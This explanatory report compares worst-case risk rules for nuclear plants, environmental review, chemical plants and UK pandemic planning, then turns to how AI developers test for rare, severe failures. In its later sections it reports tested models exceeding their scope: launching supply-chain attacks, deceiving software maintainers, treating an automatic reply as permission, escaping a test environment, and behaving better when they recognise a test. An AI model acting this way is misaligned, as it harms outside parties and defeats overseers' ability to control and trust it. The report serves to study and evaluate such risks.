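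The Presidential Commission on Three Mile Island traced part of the problem to a question that regulators and the industry had naturally asked: "What is the worst kind of equipment failure that can occur?" Both had studied large pipe breaks thoroughly and assumed that if they could control those, they needn't worry much about lesser ones. The commission wanted extensive study of combinations of minor failures, because they happen more often, and better training for the people who respond to them.

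WASH-1400 had identified the danger of small breaks almost five years before the Three Mile Island accident, though not the exact sequence that occurred there. But regulators made little use of its findings until after the accident. They then added probabilistic assessment to the older rules, which still require designers to plan for a set of specified accidents. WASH-1400 had also identified a total loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

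### US environmental review

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before it approves a project likely to have significant effects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the president, issued a rule for cases where nobody knows what the effects will be. CEQ (1986) set out that rule in full when replacing it.

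The rule applied when an agency lacked information that mattered to the decision, either because the information cost too much to get or because there was no known way to get it. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was. The agency that wanted to approve the project did the analysis itself, and the rule did not define how bad a worst case had to be.

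The courts therefore had to decide, and *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a 1989 law journal note, describes the main cases. The Army Corps of Engineers wanted to permit a supertanker port in Galveston Bay, Texas, an important nursery for fish. The Corps argued that it did not have to consider a tanker losing its entire cargo there. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the rule was meant for exactly this sort of event. In Oregon, scientists did not know what level of herbicide exposure was safe, so another court stopped the government from spraying forests until it had done a worst-case analysis.

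Agencies complained, and CEQ spent three years on the problem. In 1983 it suggested that agencies should only have to analyse harms above some minimum probability, then withdrew the idea after critics objected that it would weaken the study of rare catastrophes. In its proposal to replace the rule, CEQ (1985) blamed worst-case analysis for court decisions that required more of agencies than was reasonable. CEQ issued the final replacement rule in April 1986.

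The new rule required agencies to state what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted scientific methods. It covered "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which included low-probability catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". Agencies no longer had to indicate how probable the harm was, though CEQ encouraged them to when they had reliable figures.

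A tanker losing its entire cargo could still qualify under the new rule, because tankers are known to sink. The change mattered most for harms that nobody could rule out but for which there was little evidence. CEQ objected that the old requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", not that a worst-case analysis was impossible to write. It said the new rule would be less sensational and more careful.

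Some courts went on requiring worst-case analysis because they thought the law had demanded it even before the 1978 rule. One case concerned a ski resort in Washington state that might drive away a large herd of deer. The Forest Service did not know how many deer the area would lose, so an appeals court told it either to find out or to describe the worst case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that the law did not require a worst-case analysis and accepted CEQ's reasons for dropping the requirement. It also held that agencies did not need a complete plan for reducing the harm, because the law prohibits uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones.

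Five weeks before the ruling, the Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska. According to the 1989 law journal note, Exxon said tankers had made about nine thousand successful passages through those waters before the accident. The note argues that officials abolished the rule because it worked too well. The rule required agencies to admit how much damage their favourite projects could do, and gave opponents a way to challenge them in court.

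The court cases show that agencies had a motive to get rid of the rule, but they don't show that CEQ's reasons were insincere. Businesses sent 81 of the 184 comments on the 1985 proposal and public interest groups sent 30, and most commenters supported a change. Both explanations could be true. Because the rule's wording was vague, opponents could use it to demand an analysis of a real danger or to ask for a worse case than the one the agency had described. To settle the argument, someone would have to compare what agencies learned under each rule.

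Weiss concluded in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* that the 1986 rule alone was unlikely to bring about the major changes agencies needed to make in how they prepared their statements. In 2025 CEQ withdrew all of its regulations under the act, including that rule.

### US chemical plants

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1990 by telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make American plants assess and prevent such accidents. The EPA's rule, which covers worst cases in 40 CFR 68.25, applies to plants that have more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. The plants sent in their first reports in June 1999.

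The owner of the plant does the analysis, but the EPA specifies most of the assumptions, much as the Treasury does for insurers in its terrorism exercise. For a toxic gas, the owner has to assume that:

- The single vessel or pipe holding the most gas releases all of it within ten minutes.
- The air is very still, so the cloud spreads slowly and stays concentrated.
- Shut-off valves, sprinklers and other active safeguards do not work.
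- Passive safeguards, such as a wall around the tank, work only if they would survive the accident.

If the largest tank holds 90 tons of chlorine, the owner assumes a release of 9 tons a minute. The owner then calculates how far the gas could travel before it became too thin to cause serious lasting harm, draws a circle of that radius around the plant, and estimates how many people live inside it. A real accident would reach only some of them, because the gas would drift in one direction.

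A plant must also describe at least one alternative scenario for each toxic chemical it has to report, and at least one for its flammable chemicals as a group. The scenario must be more likely than the worst case but, if possible, still serious enough to reach people outside the plant, such as a hose breaking while workers unload a truck. Here the owner can assume ordinary weather and working safeguards like shut-off valves. The worst case shows which neighbours might be in danger, and the fire service can use the alternative to prepare for a more realistic accident.

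The results also affect the plant's safety duties. A plant can qualify for the lightest set if its worst case would not reach the public and it has had no recent accident that harmed anyone outside. Otherwise, it has to run a fuller programme to prevent accidents. An owner can therefore reduce both the paperwork and the danger by keeping less of the chemical on site or using a safer one.

In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, reported that 284 facilities had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or had moved. It estimated that at least 30 million people were no longer at risk of a toxic cloud from those facilities. The survey doesn't show how many of these changes were due to the worst-case rule, because fear of terrorism after 2001 and the cost of handling dangerous chemicals also gave owners reasons to switch.

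The EPA had planned to put the results on the internet, but security officials warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. In August 1999, Congress restricted access to the worst-case and alternative scenarios. Under the regulations that followed, people could read paper copies in government reading rooms for up to ten plants a month, plus any near their homes or workplaces. They could take notes but not make copies. Most plants also had to hold a public meeting to explain their results. People living near a plant could still learn how an accident there might affect them, but comparing plants across the country was much harder.

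A precise rule can still fail to cover the accident that happens. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The company had filed a plan for an ammonia leak, as the rule required. But the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which wasn't on the EPA's list of chemicals covered by the rule.

### UK emergency planning

The British government keeps a confidential assessment of the main risks to the country and publishes a shorter National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that officials find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office combines the results, and local councils, hospitals and emergency services use them for planning.

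Before Covid-19, the most serious of these scenarios was an influenza pandemic. Officials assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5 percent of them would die. In a country of 66 million, that is about 825,000 deaths. The register had a separate scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza, which in 2017 was that several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die.

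By mid-2023, more than 220,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates. Officials had planned for far more deaths than this, but from influenza. In the national strategy of 2011, they assumed that nobody could stop pandemic influenza from spreading. They concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead, and did little to prepare for tracing infected people's contacts on a large scale or keeping most of the population at home.

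The UK's Covid-19 inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and relied too much on a single scenario. It also found that planners had paid too little attention to preventing an outbreak from growing, and that ministers had not questioned their advisers enough. The inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range, including different versions of the same kind of risk. The government had begun using several scenarios for some risks in 2022.

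More scenarios alone would not have been enough, because ministers had not acted on many of the findings they already had. In 2016, officials held an exercise on an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. A larger exercise that year, called Cygnus, tested the plans for influenza. That was the wrong scenario, but the exercise still found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

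### Comparing the four

| Case | Who did the analysis | Did they also study likelier scenarios? | Did anyone have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | AEC laboratories and reactor designers, later a team under an outside professor | Not enough before WASH-1400 | Designers had to plan for credible accidents, but nobody had to act on WASH-740 |
| US environmental review, 1978–1986 | The agency considering the project | The worst-case rule itself did not require it | The agency had to publish the analysis but could then go ahead |
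| US chemical plants | The plant's owner, using the EPA's assumptions | Yes | The result helped decide the plant's safety duties |
| UK emergency planning | Government departments | Too rarely for pandemics | Local services had to plan, but ministers could leave gaps unfixed |

In all four cases, much of the analysis came from people with an interest in the result. The AEC wanted nuclear power to grow and suppressed an update that made it look dangerous. Even Rasmussen, an outsider, worked for an agency that had told others what it hoped he would find. His findings differed from what it hoped for, and the Lewis group then corrected his study's summary. The owner of a chemical plant has at least as strong an interest in a mild result, but less freedom to produce one, because anybody who knows the size of the tank can check the calculation. If an organisation has to analyse its own worst case,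 setting the assumptions beforehand can partly substitute for an independent analyst.

The evidence for also studying more likely failures is stronger. Nuclear regulators assumed that a plant ready for a huge pipe break could handle a small one, and British officials assumed that plans for influenza would work for other pandemics. Both assumptions were wrong. A worst case, however severe, tests a plan for a different kind of disaster only if both disasters put the same demands on people and equipment. The chemical rule reduces this problem by requiring two scenarios, but the explosion in West, Texas, shows that both can miss a danger that is not on the rule's list.

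The chemical rule also has the clearest connection between the analysis and what happens next. When a plant's worst case is terrible, the rule adds duties rather than closing the plant. Closing such plants would have shut down many water treatment works that used chlorine. Environmental agencies faced a different pressure, because a court could stop a project if its analysis was missing or inadequate, but not because an honest analysis was alarming. This gave the agencies a reason to write an analysis that would survive a lawsuit, whether or not it helped anyone choose a better project.

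Four cases are too few to tell which of these features made a requirement last. The chemical rule combined precise assumptions, more likely scenarios and graded duties, and it also dealt with the simplest kind of accident.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The EPA could define a worst case for a chemical tank without relying on anyone's imagination. A tank can't release more than it holds, and chemists can measure how poisonous the contents are and estimate how far they will spread. A nuclear reactor also contains a known amount of fuel.

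Nobody can inspect an AI model and calculate the most harm it could do. The computing power used to train it gives only a rough idea of its abilities, and the harm also depends on who uses it, which tools it has and how well other people protect their systems. A stolen model can also be copied easily, unlike a stolen tank of chlorine. The number of people alive is an upper limit on deaths, but that limit is the same for every model, so it doesn't help a developer decide which one needs more care. California's law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but gives no formula for determining whether a given model could cause it.

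A pandemic is a closer comparison, because a virus also makes copies of itself. But epidemiologists choosing a death rate can study several influenza pandemics from the last century or so, and there has been no AI catastrophe to study. The lack of a precedent also makes CEQ's 1986 standard hard to apply. Researchers may have credible evidence that a model can find weaknesses in software, but no generally accepted method for predicting what millions of copies would do with that ability.

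Developers can sometimes limit the damage an AI can do. If an AI agent can spend only $10,000 and has no other way to affect the world, its direct financial damage can't exceed $10,000. That limit depends on the confinement working, just as the AEC's confidence before 1966 depended on the containment building. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, so a developer's worst case should include confinement failing.

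AI developers could adopt the EPA's treatment of safeguards more easily than its calculations. The EPA gives a chemical plant credit in its worst case only for protection that would survive the accident. Similarly, an AI developer could count a computer that has no physical connection to a network, but not a monitoring program that the model might be able to switch off. Deciding which safeguards would survive is hard because a capable AI system, unlike a leaking gas, might look for a way around them.

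## How worst cases are measured in AI systems

An AI developer has to run a model many times to look for its worst case, whereas the owner of a chlorine tank can calculate the tank's worst case on paper. Running the model works much better for finding common failures than rare ones. If engineers can turn a fear about AI into a test, they can repeat the test for every new model and worst-case analysis can become routine, but otherwise the analysis remains a matter of judgement.

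### Average cases and worst cases

Average-case evaluation measures how a system typically performs, such as the share of exam questions it gets right. Worst-case evaluation is meant to put a limit on how often rare, severe failures happen and how bad they can be. Suppose two models each handle 9,990 of 10,000 test requests properly, so both score 99.9 percent. The first model's ten failures are all wrong dates, but the second gets nine dates wrong and once gives a stranger a workable plan for a poisoning.

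Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a 99.9 percent pass rate is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed. Safety researchers also have to show that something is absent, which is much harder than showing that it is present. A developer can prove that a model can write a working program with a single example, but to prove that it will never help anyone make a weapon, she would have to cover every request that anyone might send. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove this for a general-purpose system. Clinical trials can't cover every patient either, but they still give doctors better evidence than unstructured practice does.

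Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment to see how their claims were tested. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, all from fields where such testing is the subject of the research. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also classified the papers alone, which adds to the uncertainty.

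### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it. If the model fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the other uses, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

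If people use the model a billion times a day, even a failure rate of 0.3 percent allows up to 3 million failures a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. If the failure is a wrong refund promise, the developer may not need a more precise estimate. But if the failure is help with a pathogen, even one a day could be too many. Ruling out a higher rate would take 3 billion tests, and a person or a program would have to check each one.

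The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will ask. An attacker's requests are not random, because he keeps changing them until one works.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A pass-or-fail result leaves out how likely a model is to fail. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request in one test might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times. They can also calculate how likely the model is to give one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation.

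Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, then looked at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They used extreme-value statistics, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, the method assumes that

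ln(−ln p) = c − d × ln n

which is a straight line on a graph of ln(−ln p) against ln n. The researchers find *c* and *d* by fitting the line to the ten most dangerous queries in a small test, then extend it to a larger number of queries.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of the 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). When *n* grew tenfold, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

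| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

If the developer had asked each of her 1,000 questions only once, she would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. According to the forecast, 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

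Jones and colleagues tried this on versions of Claude from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

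Researchers also tested whether instructions such as "act as a sales assistant" might lead Claude to choose answers that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. Their forecasts had an average error of about 5 percentage points. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

Small risks also add up here, as they do in Shlegeris's list of a hundred failures. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99 percent.

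The largest deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked that it stays straight that far. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, so the study did not cover attackers who learn from failed attempts or users who find new uses for a model. A developer could partly correct for this by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, which would also make the forecast a routine part of running the product.

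### Searching for the most a model can do

Developers can also search for the worst behaviour directly instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. Jones and colleagues point out that developers who search this way can find failures too rare to happen in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Searching makes most sense when someone else will certainly search too, as with an open-weight model, which its developer can't recall after release.

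Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers asked how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built unreleased versions meant to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model, and with three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

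The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, the level at which it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

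Wallace and colleagues did not alter the Chinese models in the same way, and acknowledge that they therefore underestimated how dangerous those models could become. Their comparison probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added. Comparing a new model with those already available can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten new models scores 3 points higher than the last, each adds little risk, but the total increase is 30 points.

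Such an estimate also goes out of date. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers and struggled to carry out complex attacks from start to finish. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

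GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 78 percent of the time under those conditions. A small number of trials can be enough to show that a capability is present. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, since a larger budget or a human partner could have helped them.

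A worst-case search can show that a model is at least as dangerous as the search found, but it can't rule out that the model is more dangerous. AISI therefore describes the result of one such search as the least the models can do. Failing a test with little computing power is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes which tasks they can solve.

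### Testing with the safeguards off

Zero Energy tested whether the models could break into a network when AISI told them to. In September 2026, AISI reported on whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. The model was doing a security test in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install.

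Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval even after noting that it was probably automatic.

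The 29.2 percent figure was measured with Astra's filters off, so it does not show how often the public version, which has them, attacks someone. It is more like the EPA's worst case for a chemical plant, in which the owner has to assume that the shut-off valves fail. Testing with the filters off helps a developer judge what would happen if someone bypassed them or stole the model, and how much it is relying on them. If the filters caught 99 of every 100 such attacks, the rate would fall to about 0.3 percent. To know whether they do, the developer has to run the test again with the filters on.

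AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. It might have taken more risks because no real person could be hurt, or fewer because it suspected someone was watching.

Another AISI evaluation gave agents access to the real internet, rather than a simulation, while they tried to solve a hacking challenge. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters off, took the other two. AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet, and OpenAI reports this as a possible contributing cause. The results make it harder to attribute all such behaviour to models treating their environment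 as a simulation. They also show that a worst-case test can do harm if the test environment isn't secure.

Other tests made Astra look safer than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a broad simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious warnings, about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

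These results are consistent with AISI's, because a model can behave better across a wide range of tasks and worse in the few situations that could lead it to attack. A developer would conclude from the average alone that Astra was an improvement, but might think from AISI's test alone that it was worse in every way. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

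### A trial with people

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety filters running. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

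The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This is no evidence that AI helped, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by just over two and a half.

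The AI group did slightly better on other measures. 68.8 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though chance could explain the difference. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a combined analysis of the tasks that they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong advice about which genetic material to order, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

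The trial is valuable because it measured what people could do with their hands, which no written test can. But it is an average-case evaluation because it compares groups of typical novices. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to succeed who would otherwise have failed, a group of 77 would have about a 7 percent chance of including such a person. The trial also did not cover teams, people with much laboratory experience, or anyone prepared to spend years on the project.

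The models are also old by the field's standards. The trial ended about a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An eight-week trial with 153 people is much harder to repeat for every new model than a computer test. A company could run a smaller trial more often, but it would then be even less likely to detect a modest effect.

### Tail outcomes within reach and beyond it

These methods work best on harms that start with a recognisable act by a single model, such as giving dangerous instructions or breaking into a network. They say much less about how many people would die or how much money would be lost. Suppose a developer wants to know the chance that one of its agents causes a billion dollars of damage, California's threshold, by corrupting a popular piece of software. For that to happen:

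- A customer has to give the agent a task that tempts it to attack.
- The agent has to make the attack.
- The safeguards have to miss it.
- The people who maintain the software have to accept the corrupted code.
- Enough companies have to install it before anyone notices.

AISI's simulation helps estimate the chance of an attack, and the developer can test its own safeguards and study what its customers ask for, but what happens after the code leaves the company depends on people the developer doesn't know. If the developer's estimates of the last two probabilities could each be wrong by a factor of ten, its estimate of the whole chain could be wrong by a factor of 100. The underwriters in Carpenter's proposal could reduce this uncertainty using the record of past cyberattacks, but they would still be estimating the probabilities rather than measuring them.

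Some tail outcomes cannot be measured directly because they never occur within a single test. One example is a militant group improving its weapons over several years with help from many different models. Human extinction is another, although researchers can test for things that might lead to it, such as a model's ability to escape from a locked-down computer.

Testing is also weak against a model that behaves well because it detects the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is deceptive. Suppose also that an honest model would pass the safety tests 99 percent of the time, and a deceptive one 90 percent. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is still about 4.6 percent. More tests of the same kind may barely help, because a model that detected one would probably detect the others. Researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish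 from real use, or a way to read its internal workings.

Finally, somebody has to think of a failure before anyone can test for it. AISI found that information from earlier incidents was a valuable guide to what to test in Astra, and thinks researchers could use this approach on a much larger scale. But it calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Premortems and written scenarios can help people think of some of these failures. In the imagined premortem, for example, the team realised that someone needed to test full-day runs.

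## The view that understanding present systems should come first

AI developers can't calculate the most harm a model could do, and they can't test for a failure that nobody has imagined. Some people conclude that researchers should first learn how present models work, because until they do, worst-case analysis is mostly guesswork. Others put present systems first because they think governments should deal with the harm AI is already doing, such as unfair decisions about loans and jobs, before they turn to disasters that may never happen.

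Someone can easily accept one of these positions and reject the other. Dario Amodei, for example, wants much more research into how models work because he worries about what future models might do. A campaigner against biased lending software may want a new law this year and have no interest in how the software works.

### Guesses about systems nobody understands

The US Atomic Energy Commission's early estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident varied enormously. Norman Rasmussen's team later produced better estimates by tracing how particular pumps, valves and operators fail. On this view, people who worry about runaway AI should likewise learn how present systems work before they argue about how likely it is.

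*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why those odds are hard to settle. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from the rules and the number of cards. People who forecast AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, so they offer personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

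Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually give forecasters something like the poker player's knowledge. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Amodei points out that an ordinary program does something because a programmer told it to, whereas AI developers only set the conditions for training, which produces billions of numbers that nobody designed. Without seeing inside a model, researchers can neither rule out that it tends to deceive people nor find firm evidence that it does. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find completely convincing and others find ridiculous, and Amodei can sympathise with both reactions.

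### What researchers can see inside a model

A model contains many simple units called neurons. Some respond to a single idea, but most respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. This happens because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few patterns, called features.

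Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how one feature activates another. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

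Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them. If a feature for deceiving the developer was no easier to find than any other, the researchers probably missed it.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave a practical example of what interpretability can add. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on how it had tested the model, described patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Part of its good behaviour in tests had therefore depended on recognising that it was being tested, which researchers could not have learned from test scores alone.

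Interpretability can also show that a model's explanation of its own work is wrong. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

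In an experiment that Amodei mentions, one group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The team that failed could send the model messages but could not see its internals or training data. This is good evidence that such access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability would find a flaw nobody had planted, because the teams had been told to look for something wrong and could also search the training data for clues.

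Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Present tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. His team had also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler statistical method at using a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. He still recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several.

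A better tool could make a large difference. In the last section's example, passing the tests only lowered the chance that a model was deceptive from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. Suppose an internal scan catches 80 percent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the tests. If the scan finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1 percent. If the scan flags the model, the chance rises to about 43 percent, which would justify a much closer look.

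Nobody knows the real detection rate of such a scan, because researchers have no collection of naturally deceptive models to test it on. Amodei also warns developers against training a model on the scan's results. A model trained this way might learn only to produce a clean scan.

### How long can worst-case analysis wait?

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which was sooner than he was betting on.

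People who wait to fully understand today's models before they study catastrophes may start too late if companies keep building in the meantime. They could ask companies to pause until researchers catch up, but that would be drastic, and many people who want to learn by building would reject it.

Researchers also need some idea of what to look for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to check. Similarly, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors described deceptive alignment years before Anthropic looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for signs that it recognised tests. Without the worry that a model might behave well only when watched, researchers would have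 had less reason to look.

Interpretability therefore deserves a large share of research effort, but it doesn't have to come before worst-case analysis. Researchers can use a worst-case scenario to decide what to look for inside a model, and what they find can make the scenario more or less credible.

### Present harms first

In June 2023, soon after the statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. It also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

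Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the statement on the day it appeared. They argued that if its signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was still some way off, as the essay supposed most did, governments should give more weight to harms that were already happening and that governments could already reduce.

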